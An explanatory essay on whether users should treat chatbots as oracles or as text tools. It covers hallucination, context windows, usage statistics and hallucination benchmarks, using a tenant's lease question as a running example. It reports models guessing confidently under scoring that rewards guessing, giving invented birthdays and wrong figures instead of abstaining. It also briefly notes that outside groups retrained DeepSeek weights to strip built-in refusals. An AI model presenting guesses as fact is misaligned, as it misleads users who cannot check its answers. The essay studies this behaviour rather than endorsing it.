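# Oracle or text tool: what chat interfaces lead users to expect of language models

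## Two pictures of a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that people use by typing a message and reading the reply. The best known, ChatGPT, came out in November 2022, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts its users at more than a billion. ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that take a sequence of text and assign probabilities to what comes next. An LLM writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Users see almost none of this. The screen shows them an empty box that accepts any question, then a reply in fluent prose. Many people use the chatbot as a source that has the answers. How well that works depends a good deal on what text is in the model's input when it replies.

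A tenant who wants to move out early might ask a chatbot, "When does my lease let me leave?" The tenant could type only that question or paste the whole lease above it.

With the bare question, the model has only seven words and the system prompt, a set of instructions that the product's maker places before the conversation and that users usually don't see. The lease isn't in the conversation, and it was almost certainly not in the text that the developer trained the model on. Any facts in the reply therefore have to come from the weights, the numbers that training fixed and that hold whatever the model has learned. The weights hold general information about leases, such as that many run for a fixed term, many require a month or two of notice, and some contain a break clause. A good reply sets out those possibilities and includes a request for the lease, while a bad one gives a plausible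 notice period as if it were this tenant's. Both are answers from memory, meaning that their facts come from the weights alone.

Pasting in the lease puts it in the context window, which is all the text the model can take into account when it writes the next token, up to a size limit. The model can then find the clause on early termination and restate it. An answer that draws its facts from text in the context window is called a grounded answer, whether the user or a search supplied the text.

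Suppose the reply gives sixty days and the lease requires ninety. That is a hallucination, a fluent statement by a model that is false or that its sources do not support. Grounding makes this error less likely, but a model can still misread a clause or add a condition that isn't there. Grounding also doesn't help with missing text. The tenant pasted in the lease but not the housing law, which in many places overrides parts of a lease.

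A mental model is a user's working idea of how a system operates and what it can do. One mental model of a chatbot, the oracle picture, is the expectation that it knows the answer and only has to be asked. Another, the text-tool picture, is the view that a model is best used to transform or examine text someone gives it.

The two pictures lead to different predictions about the lease question. If the chatbot is an oracle, both versions of the request should work about equally well, because the quality of the answer depends on how good the chatbot is and how hard the question is. A tenant who gets a poor answer should then switch to a stronger chatbot or ask again more clearly. If the chatbot is a text tool, a stronger one won't help, because no improvement in the model will put this tenant's lease into its weights. Even a modest model has a fair chance of answering correctly if the request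 includes the clause. The pictures also lead users to expect mistakes in different places. Someone who expects an oracle will be wary of hard questions, and the lease question is easy for anyone who can read the lease, though nobody could answer it reliably without it.

For many questions, the difference between the two pictures doesn't matter. The capital of Australia appears so often in training text that a current model will get it right from memory, and a user who treats the model as an oracle loses nothing by trusting it. But holding either picture too firmly leads to a predictable kind of mistake. One is overreliance, which is accepting a wrong answer, as when a tenant gives notice based on a sixty-day period that the model invented. The other is underreliance, which is rejecting a right answer. For example, a user might reject "Canberra" because the prompt didn't include a source for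 it.

### A calculator for words

The slogan for the text-tool picture comes from the software developer and blogger Simon Willison, who published *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"* in April 2023 (Willison, 2023). He argued that using these systems as search engines was one of the most common mistakes people made with them. He thought the mistake was easy to understand, because a model will produce an answer to any question, and for many questions the answer is fine.

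He argued against relying on it mostly because a model is too small to keep every fact in its training text. This is clearest in small models. LLaMA 7B, an early model from Meta, fits in a 3.9-gigabyte file, which holds an astonishing amount of information for its size but far too little to answer every question. He also worried about disputed facts. A search engine lets the reader compare versions and see who supports each, whereas a model may return something like an average of every opinion in its training text, without the sources.

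Willison therefore argued that people should use language models for language, and paste in any particular facts the task needs. His examples were summarizing an essay, answering a question about paragraphs included in the prompt, extracting facts from an article, rewording a passage to be punchier or more professional, suggesting titles, finding a word from a vague description, and playful uses such as turning business advice into an anecdote about sea otters running a kayak shop.

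The list is a bit broader than the advice. Summaries, extraction and rewrites all work on text that the user supplies. The thesaurus does not, and neither does his suggestion of asking how Alexander Hamilton would rebut an argument. Those two uses draw on vocabulary and knowledge of Hamilton stored in the model's weights. But as with the rest of the list, the user can judge the result by reading it. A person hunting for a word recognizes it on sight, and nobody needs the otters to be accurate. The bare lease question fails on this count as well, because a tenant who hasn't got the lease out can't tell whether "sixty days" or "ninety days" is right. The text-tool picture therefore contains two pieces of advice: to give the model the facts it needs and, where that isn't possible, to prefer jobs in which a bad result is easy to spot.

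Willison drew his explanation of why memory blurs from *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, an essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023). The essay opens with a 2013 incident in which workers at a German construction company photocopied a floor plan whose three rooms were labeled 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters. On the copy, all three rooms were labeled 14.13. The photocopier scanned each page and compressed the image before printing it. To save space, it stored a single copy of any regions that looked alike, and it had stored one label for all three rooms. This is lossy compression, which permanently discards some of the original, unlike lossless compression, which can restore every character. The fault was dangerous because the wrong numbers were crisp and readable, whereas smudged ones would have sent people back to the original plan.

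Chiang then asked readers to imagine compressing all the text on the web to fit on a server with one percent of the necessary space. An algorithm could do this by storing statistical regularities instead of the words. Exact quotations would be lost, but an interface that took questions could return the gist. Chiang proposed that ChatGPT is much like this, a blurry JPEG of the web (JPEG is the common lossy format for photographs). The blur is hard to notice because the output is always grammatical. On this account, hallucinations are compression artifacts, like the room labels. If ninety-nine percent of the original is missing, a large part of any reconstruction will be made up, and readers can catch the errors only by comparing it with the original.

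Chiang's comparison with lossy storage fits the lease well, because a notice period is a small, arbitrary number, the sort of detail that such storage replaces with a typical one. It fits less well where an answer follows from a general rule, as Chiang's own discussion of arithmetic helps to show. He pointed out that the most compact way to store a million worked sums is to derive the rules of arithmetic and keep those, which reproduce every sum exactly, including sums nobody ever wrote down. GPT-3, the 2020 model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, had evidently not derived them, since it was nearly always right on two-digit additions and subtractions but right only about ten percent of the time on five-digit ones. Leading models in 2026 add five-digit numbers without difficulty, but Chiang's reasoning still holds. A model that has learned a general method can use it to produce exact answers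 from memory. The notice period in one private lease follows from no rule, so a model needs the text of the lease to supply it.

Chiang left open whether anyone could get rid of fabrication while keeping the harmless blur of restating things in other words. He would drop the analogy if models' output became as good as the text they learned from. He closed by asking how much use a blurry copy is to people who still have the original. Willison's advice amounts to a reply, which is to give the model the original and have it read and reword that.

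A search tool can supply the text instead of the user. Willison described how this worked in Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard, two early chatbots with search attached. The model identifies a question that a search might help with, the system runs the search, and the results go into the context window as a prompt the user never sees. The effect is the same as if the user had run the search and pasted in the results. The same chat box may therefore answer from memory or from search results, which makes it harder for users to know which kind of answer they are reading. A search could find the local housing statute for the tenant, but is unlikely to find the lease. Search also didn't stop hallucination in 2023, when Willison caught both products inserting invented details into text that should have come entirely from the search results. By 2025, he had revised his view of search as the tools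 improved.

Willison also recorded the objections to his slogan. The writer and developer Andy Baio pointed out that calculators are repeatable. The same keys always give the same result, while a language model gives a slightly different reply each time it gets the same prompt. Willison conceded the point. It matters because repeatability is how people come to trust a calculator. A few correct sums are good evidence that the next one will be correct. A tenant who asks a language model about the lease and gets a sound answer today has weaker evidence that the same question will get a sound answer tomorrow.

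Anthony Bucci's objection, which Willison added in December 2023, concerns the interface. A calculator has well-defined uses and controls, and it behaves in a known way when someone presses them, whereas a chatbot's uses are open-ended and unspecified. This seems the more serious of the two objections. A calculator has no key for a question about a lease, so its owner never wonders whether it can answer one. A chatbot accepts the question whether or not the user supplies the lease, and returns a paragraph either way. "Calculator for words" is decent advice about how to use a chatbot, but it is wrong as a description of what users see, and users who haven't heard the advice have only the interface to guide them.

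### Two senses of "oracle"

Calling a chatbot an "oracle" can mean two things. The chatbot may be an authority on facts, such as what the lease requires or when a law took effect, or on what the user should think or do, such as whether the landlord is being unreasonable or whether to leave the apartment. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses "oracle" only for personal questions of the second kind and excludes factual tasks.

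Expecting a chatbot to know the answer makes most sense for factual questions, which have a correct answer. People can bring the same expectation to personal decisions, where they can't check for mistakes in the same way. A tenant can check the answer "sixty days" against the lease, but no document can show that the tenant should have stayed. The text-tool picture also changes for personal decisions, because a user can paste in the lease but not everything that bears on a decision to move.

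Americans appear more willing to use AI to look up answers than to get personal advice. For *AI Usage* (2026), YouGov asked 1,082 adult US citizens in April 2026 whether they had ever used AI for various tasks. Sixty percent had looked up the answer to a question, and 20% said they had not and would not consider it. For advice on a personal matter, the figures were 25% and 50%. Health advice, which mixes fact and decision, fell in between, at 30% and 42%. The survey's overall margin of error is 3.9 points, and it is larger for individual tasks because each respondent saw only a random 15 of the 23, but the gap between looking up answers and getting personal advice is far too wide for this to matter.

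### How much of the use is asking

The most detailed evidence on what people do with chatbots comes from OpenAI's records. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans. The team, from OpenAI and universities, used an automated classifier so that no researcher read users' messages. According to OpenAI's summary of the paper, *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages were "asking," 40% "doing," and 11% "expressing," a category for reflection and play.

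The same paper sorted messages by topic. Search Engine Journal reported that information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% of use in a year, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. According to the paper, information-seeking seemed to be a very close substitute for web search. Willison had called this use a mistake two years earlier, though by the time of the paper ChatGPT could run searches itself.

More recent figures confirm that information-seeking has grown but cast some doubt on the size of the increase. OpenAI now publishes regular statistics under the name Signals, and its October 2026 release covers a million consumer messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, analyzed the data and found that writing fell from 34.1% of messages to 21.4%, while practical guidance grew by two points to 28.1%. Practical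 guidance, which covers tutoring, how-to instructions, brainstorming and questions about health or exercise, has been the largest topic since March 2025. Information-seeking now accounts for about one message in five, roughly level with writing, but Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, notes that its rise is smaller than in the earlier data, where it went from 14% to 24%. The new release uses a larger sample and restates the earlier months, so its series doesn't line up exactly with the old one.

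The share of asking also depends on the setting. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that asking remained the largest category outside work, while at work people were more than twice as likely as elsewhere to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 67.8% of consumer messages in September 2026 were unrelated to work. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when OpenAI matched American work messages to a standard list of job activities, making decisions ranked first, at 21.6%. Requests related to giving advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year.

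These are all shares of a fast-growing total, so people may be writing more with ChatGPT than before even though writing's share has fallen. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also leaves out business accounts and the company's coding agent, Codex, where much of the text-tool work probably happens. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* provides an outside check, using ChatGPT histories shared by volunteers. It covers 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 American adults between July 2025 and June 2026. The largest subject was health, at one conversation in ten. The volunteers are not a random sample, but the result fits the picture of ChatGPT as a product that people consult.

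Looking things up has a larger lead in surveys, which count people instead of messages. YouGov found that 60% of respondents had used AI to look up an answer, 30% to summarize text, and 24% to draft or proofread it. Since 31% said they never use AI tools, close to nine in ten of the rest must have used them to look something up.

A question is weak evidence of what the person asking it believes, so the number of questions people ask chatbots doesn't show that the oracle picture has won. Part of the problem is how messages are categorized. OpenAI (2026) defines asking messages as those seeking information or advice that will help the user be better informed or make better decisions. That definition combines both senses of "oracle" in one number and ignores where the facts are to come from. The tenant who types the bare question and the tenant who pastes in the lease first both count as asking,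 although the second is doing what Willison recommended.

The "doing" category also mixes the two uses. A request for a letter to the landlord citing the law on deposits is a writing task, but unless the model runs a search, it cites the law from memory. Still, many writing requests do use the model as a text tool. The United Nations University notes in its summary of the NBER paper that in two-thirds of writing requests, users had the model modify text they supplied.

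The message also doesn't show what the user does with the reply. People ask strangers questions at bus stops without thinking them infallible. Someone may ask a chatbot for a first idea and check it afterwards, or ask because a wrong answer about a film's release date would do no harm, or ask because the last twenty answers were good. The same seven words about a lease could come from a tenant about to give notice or from one who only wants to know which clause to look for. Telling them apart takes evidence about what users believe and whether they check the answers.

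Not everyone regards oracle-like use as a problem. David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author of the NBER paper, has described people using ChatGPT as an advisor, a guide, an oracle and a mentor, and he considers this part of its usefulness, in addition to finishing tasks faster. Chatterji and colleagues likewise attribute its economic value to decision support, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. OpenAI adds that asking is a growing and highly rated kind of use, and concludes that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor. That may well be right, but high ratings measure satisfaction, and a tenant who is confidently given the wrong notice period can be satisfied with the answer until they discover the mistake.

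## What the model does with a typed question

When the tenant types "When does my lease let me leave?" and presses enter, the product builds a longer text around the question and sends it to the model. As Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, the software joins the question to the system prompt, and a product with search also appends the web documents it finds. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026), a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, also lists the earlier turns of the conversation, the results of any tools, and material that the product stores outside the model, such as documents and a profile of the user.

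By the time the tenant asks a second question, the assembled text might read like this invented example. (Real products separate the parts with special markers instead of words.)

> Instructions from the maker: answer briefly and helpfully. Today is December 5, 2026. Saved notes about this user: rents an apartment, prefers plain English. The user wrote, "When does my lease let me leave?" The assistant wrote, "Many leases ask for 30 to 60 days' notice. What does yours say about ending early?" The user wrote, "It's for one year and started in June. Can I go in March?" The assistant wrote,

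The text breaks off where the reply should begin, and the model continues it. The text includes the first reply, but the model has no separate record of having written it. At every turn, the model processes the whole conversation again as one document. (Products save some computation from earlier turns, but the reply still depends on the whole text.) If someone changed the figure in the first reply to ninety days, the model would continue from that figure. If the conversation outgrows the context window, the product has to drop or shorten part of it, though the tenant can still scroll up and read all of it.

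### One token at a time

At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token it could write next, given everything before it:

P(next token | all tokens so far)

The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. The probability of a reply made of tokens w₁ to wₙ is the product of the probabilities of each token given those before it, P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁). Every factor also depends on the assembled text that precedes the reply.

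Suppose the tenant hasn't pasted in the lease and the reply so far is "Your notice period is". The model gives 50% to "30", 30% to "60" and 20% to "90" (invented figures that ignore every other token). If the software always takes the most likely token, the tenant gets "30" every time. It can also pick a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one. At T = 0.5 this means squaring them, which turns 50, 30 and 20 into about 66, 24 and 11. A low temperature makes replies more predictable, but a tenant who asks twice may still get two different notice periods. Andy Baio cited this lack of repeatability as an objection to the calculator comparison.

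If the draw gives "60", that token becomes part of the text and whatever follows has to fit it, so the reply may go on to explain why sixty days is standard. On the screen, "60" looks the same as it would have if its probability had been 99%. If the user pastes in the lease, the text also includes the clause requiring ninety days, and a capable model will put nearly all the probability on "90".

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which are wrong, because his birthday is in the autumn.

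Models that reason before they answer run the same loop for longer. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, likely because the model receives tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than individual letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, reliably gets such questions right by first spelling the word out. The letters become part of the text, so later steps can use them. This helps with anything a model can work out from the information it already has, but it can't supply missing facts such as the tenant's notice period.

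### Weights, context and storage

Lin separates three things that people call a chatbot's memory. Parametric memory is whatever training left in the weights, which Lin describes as a lossy and biased compression of the training data. Contextual memory is the text in the context window. External memory is anything the product keeps outside the model, including logs, user profiles and document collections. The three differ in what they can supply:

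| | Weights | Context window | External storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant's lease | How leases usually work, but not this lease | The exact clause, if the tenant pastes or attaches it | The file, if the tenant uploaded it earlier and the product retrieves it |
| Yesterday's news | Nothing, because training ended before it happened | The story, if the user or a search supplies it | Articles in a search index, once the product fetches them |
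| Last week's chat | Nothing, because chatting doesn't change the weights | Nothing in a new conversation, unless the product puts it there | A log or saved note, if the product kept one and uses it |

External storage only helps when the product copies something from it into the context window. A chatbot that greets the tenant by name can do so because the software found a note and added it to the text, not because the model learned the name the way it learned English.

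Some people believe the model learns from every chat and remembers the user, and others believe it remembers nothing. Lin counts these opposite beliefs as a single misconception. The model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but the product around it may store a great deal, and the company may use its logs to train a later model. Lin advises asking where a particular product stores information and how it reuses it. A tenant who mentioned the ninety-day clause last week and now opens a new chat can't tell from the empty text box whether the product saved the clause, saved only a note that the user is thinking of moving, or saved nothing.

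### From continuing text to answering

In pretraining, a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights to raise the probability P that it gives to each actual next token. The adjustments aim to minimize cross-entropy, the average of −log P over those tokens. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0, so the loss is large when the model gives the actual next token a probability close to zero.

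The resulting base model continues documents. Given only the tenant's question, it may well write four more questions, because questions like that often appear in FAQs. It may also continue the text as a forum post about a terrible landlord. Both are plausible continuations, so neither is a malfunction.

Post-training makes a helpful-sounding answer the model's most likely continuation of a question. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's replies, and the developer turns their preferences into a reward signal for further training.

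Both methods change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Lin therefore rejects the idea of a neutral model under a removable filter, though many products also have filters. DeepSeek's official app, for example, uses filters on the company's servers to interrupt DeepSeek-R1's replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but part of the censorship is in the model's weights. Anyone can download those weights, so outside groups have trained them further on uncensored answers and produced versions that refuse less and still reason well.

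When the tenant asks about the lease without including its text, post-training makes the model likely to produce something that reads like an answer anyway. It can also make the model likely to reply, "Could you paste in the clause?" Which reply the tenant gets depends partly on what the developer rewarded.

### Why the reply may be a guess

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace guessing to two causes, one in pretraining and one in the way developers test models. They first show that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains none. The proof connects writing to the simpler task of telling valid statements from plausible false ones. Take a set that is half valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half random errors. Count the model as judging a statement valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|,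 where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration by comparing how often the model's own output lands above the cutoff with how often real text does. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones will therefore write many wrong ones.

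For facts like these, which follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. This reasoning builds on Alan Turing's finding that the share of things seen once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, so this minimum is close to zero for them.

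This applies to a model that has only been pretrained. Post-training could in principle teach a model to hold back, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would never be wrong, and Kalai and colleagues cite several methods that have reduced hallucination. But they think the tests developers use encourage guessing.

Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If p is the chance that the model's best answer is right, guessing scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing never does worse on average. A request for more information, such as asking the tenant for the lease, would also score 0, the same as a wrong answer.

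Kalai and colleagues propose charging for mistakes and stating the charge in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The average score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have the right figure in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that appeared in *Nature*.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should abstain. Under the usual marking, the same guess is worth +0.6. At an 80% chance the average is +0.2, and answering pays.

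The choice of marking scheme can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard that counts only right answers puts o4-mini first. If each right answer earns a point and each mistake loses one, GPT-5-mini comes first, averaging −0.05 per question against −0.56 for o4-mini. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

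The arithmetic is sound, but it is less certain how much of the guessing it explains, because benchmark scores don't directly adjust a model's weights. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores influence models through selection, since developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by these scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct route, in which RLHF rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when a search doesn't find the answer, a guess still scores at least as well as admitting the failure.

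Still, hallucination is not inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can abstain on those questions instead of answering falsely.

### What has changed in tests and models

Some tests now penalize a wrong answer more than an abstention. One is *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge that cites Kalai and colleagues' argument. Its net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test, also uses it in a widely watched index of overall model ability. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the current index. The hallucination rate, the share of a model's non-correct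 responses that are wrong answers rather than, for example, abstentions, makes up another 5%. VentureBeat reported that each counted for 6.25% in version 4 of the index.

The new weights discourage guessing less than version 4's did. For a model that gets half the questions right and gives wrong answers to 30% of the others, one more guess would raise its index score under version 4 only if the guess had better than about an 83% chance of being right. Under the current weights, the threshold is about 59%. That is still far stricter than a plain accuracy test, where any chance above zero is enough. Much of the rest of the index, including a 1,000-question exam called HLE-Diamond, still gives credit only for correct answers or completed tasks.

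Models have improved as well. The best net score on AA-Omniscience was 13 when version 4 of the index came out. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* now lists a best score of 54, on a version with the easiest questions removed. But newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is about the same.

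It's also unclear how well models follow a stated threshold. When Kalai and colleagues wrote the scoring rule into the SimpleQA questions, four leading models of early 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) abstained more as the penalty for mistakes rose, but not enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points per mistake, all four scored below the zero they would have got by never answering. The researchers also had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed, treating scatter like that in the three birthdays as a warning sign. This reduced errors but also accuracy under the ordinary rules, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would have had reason to reject it. With the scoring rule stated in the question, it raised every model's score.

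Small models do worse. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of t = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. In another test, Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers, and the threshold still made almost no difference. Offering the models the option to abstain therefore affected them far more than the penalty for a mistake did. When forced to answer, they were right on 35% to 61% of the questions, so many of the abstentions at the 91% rate must have withheld a correct answer.

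Some models have a usable internal confidence signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the confidence of Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, predicts whether it will abstain. Without a threshold in its instructions, however, the model becomes more likely to abstain than to answer only when its confidence falls below about 39%. A tenant deciding when to give notice would want a much higher threshold, but the question alone doesn't include that information.

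### More than autocomplete

The idea that a chatbot is "just autocomplete" comes first among Lin's six misconceptions, because it confuses the objective of pretraining with the system people use. Next-token prediction accurately describes each step, but post-training has changed the probabilities, and the product has added instructions, search and other tools. The software can run some of the model's output as a command, such as a database query, and put the result back into the text. The model then continues from facts that it could not have produced from its weights. In a related point about errors, Kalai and colleagues say that writing one word at a time is statistically no more significant for a model than for a human speaker.

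Lin discusses two other misconceptions about model output. The first is that models give "the average of the internet", which is close to Willison's worry about disputed facts. Lin replies that a model learns a range of continuations, including rare ones, and that bland replies usually reflect product choices such as a low temperature. The second is that models only repeat memorized text. They do reproduce some passages word for word, but most output recombines patterns from many sources. Lin also lists Chiang's "blurry JPEG" among the slogans that mislead when people treat them as a complete theory. Lin seems to accept it as a description of the weights alone, having also called them a lossy compression.

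The last misconception is again a pair of opposites, that models think like humans and that they understand nothing. Lin thinks it is more useful to ask which tasks a given system performs reliably. The answer can change while the model stays the same. In a 2024 randomized trial that Lin describes, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In a follow-up trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI combined their assessments. These doctors were 82% to 85% accurate, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources.

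## How reliable answers are from memory, supplied text and search

Willison's advice assumes that a model answers more reliably from text in its context window than from memory. A controlled test would ask the same model the same questions with and without the relevant text. Most well-known tests cover only one source of answers (memory, supplied text or search), and each has its own questions and its own way of counting mistakes.

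### From memory

Researchers test a model's memory by turning off search and asking short questions with one right answer. SimpleQA Verified is a set of 1,000 such questions. Google made it from OpenAI's SimpleQA by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting the answer key. About three quarters of the answers are a date, a person, a number or a place, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*. A second model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

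Google and Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, calculate scores from these grades differently. Epoch reports the share of all questions that the model got right. Google takes the harmonic mean of that share and the share of attempted questions that the model got right, so a model scores higher if it declines questions it would have got wrong. For example, if one model gets 50% right, gets 10% wrong and declines the rest, Google's method gives it 0.625. A second model that gets 55% right and 45% wrong scores 0.55. Epoch's method ranks the second model higher, with 55% against 50%.

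The instructions matter even more than the formula. When Epoch asked the questions without added instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch began adding a line that tells the model to treat the questions as a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch retired its older scores. The new scores measure how much a model can recall when told to guess, but not whether it would otherwise have declined questions it couldn't answer.

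*AA-Omniscience* gives the model the opposite instruction, to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Its questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system generates them from authoritative sources and removes those that are too easy for leading models. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partly correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty as not attempted. Like the false birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, "28.0" is in the right format, and a reader would have to know the figure already or look it up to notice the mistake.

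When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models got more questions right than wrong, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8. The current version has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. Artificial Analysis ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first on it with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The net scores hide a large difference in how these models behave. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%, so a net score of 46 means that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, so if c is the share of questions it got right, the share it got wrong is 0.11 × (1 − c), and

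c − 0.11 × (1 − c) = 0.54

which makes c about 0.59 and the share it got wrong about 0.05. Fable recalls more of the answers, but it also gives more than four times as many false ones. Leaving aside partly correct replies, an answer from Carbon on this test is right about 93% of the time, and one from Fable about 76%. A user who can check the answers might reasonably prefer Fable, while one who can't is better off with Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate of all, at 4%, but it must get fewer than half the questions right, or its net score would put it in the top three.

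These error rates are for facts that few people outside a profession would know. They are a poor guide to how well models recall well-known facts, such as the capital of Australia, and they probably make recall look worse than it is for the questions people usually ask.

### From supplied text

Tests that supply a document measure faithfulness, meaning whether the reply sticks to that document. This differs from factual accuracy, because a summary can be faithful to a document that is wrong. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* treats the two separately.

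The AI company Vectara has models summarize a private set of articles, then uses another model to flag summaries that contain unsupported information. A copy of the August 2025 leaderboard at Ecosyste.ms shows that 0.7% of summaries were flagged for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, with average lengths of 65 and 80 words. Vectara then introduced a harder set of articles, meant to better reflect complex business use. *The Hallucination Showdown* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the rates on the new set were 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the test changed, the higher rates don't show that models became worse at summarizing. The typical mistake is adding a detail that the article doesn't contain.

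The 0.2-point gap between those two models is too small to choose by, partly because the judge is itself a model and makes mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) proposes a replacement judge because of limitations in existing detectors. It gives the judge examples of hallucinations that people have labeled, and it covers question answering as well as summaries. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue in *HalluHard* that such tests mix up hallucination with obedience, because a model told to use only the document has to leave out other things it knows. If a model summarizing an article about a company correctly adds that the company is based in Oslo, the summary is unfaithful but does the reader no harm. For the tenant's lease, obedience is what matters, because a true statement about how most leases work is a mistake if the reply presents it as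 a term of this one.

Long documents are harder for models. Surge AI's GDP.pdf test uses 100 professional documents totalling 4,592 pages, and the evidence for an answer may be spread across text, tables, charts, footnotes and exclusions. Experts wrote 1,275 grading criteria, and a reply earns credit only if it meets every criterion for its task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra earned credit on 33.2% of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 28.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 26.2%.

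Those figures are low partly because the marking is strict. There are about 13 criteria per document. If each document has one task, and a model meets each criterion independently with probability q, then a 33.2% pass rate means q¹³ is about 0.33, so q is about 0.92. A model that meets more than nine criteria in ten would still fail two tasks in three. Many of the failures may also be omissions, such as a missed exclusion, rather than inventions. An omission would still mislead the tenant if the reply quoted the clause on early termination correctly but missed the footnote that limits it.

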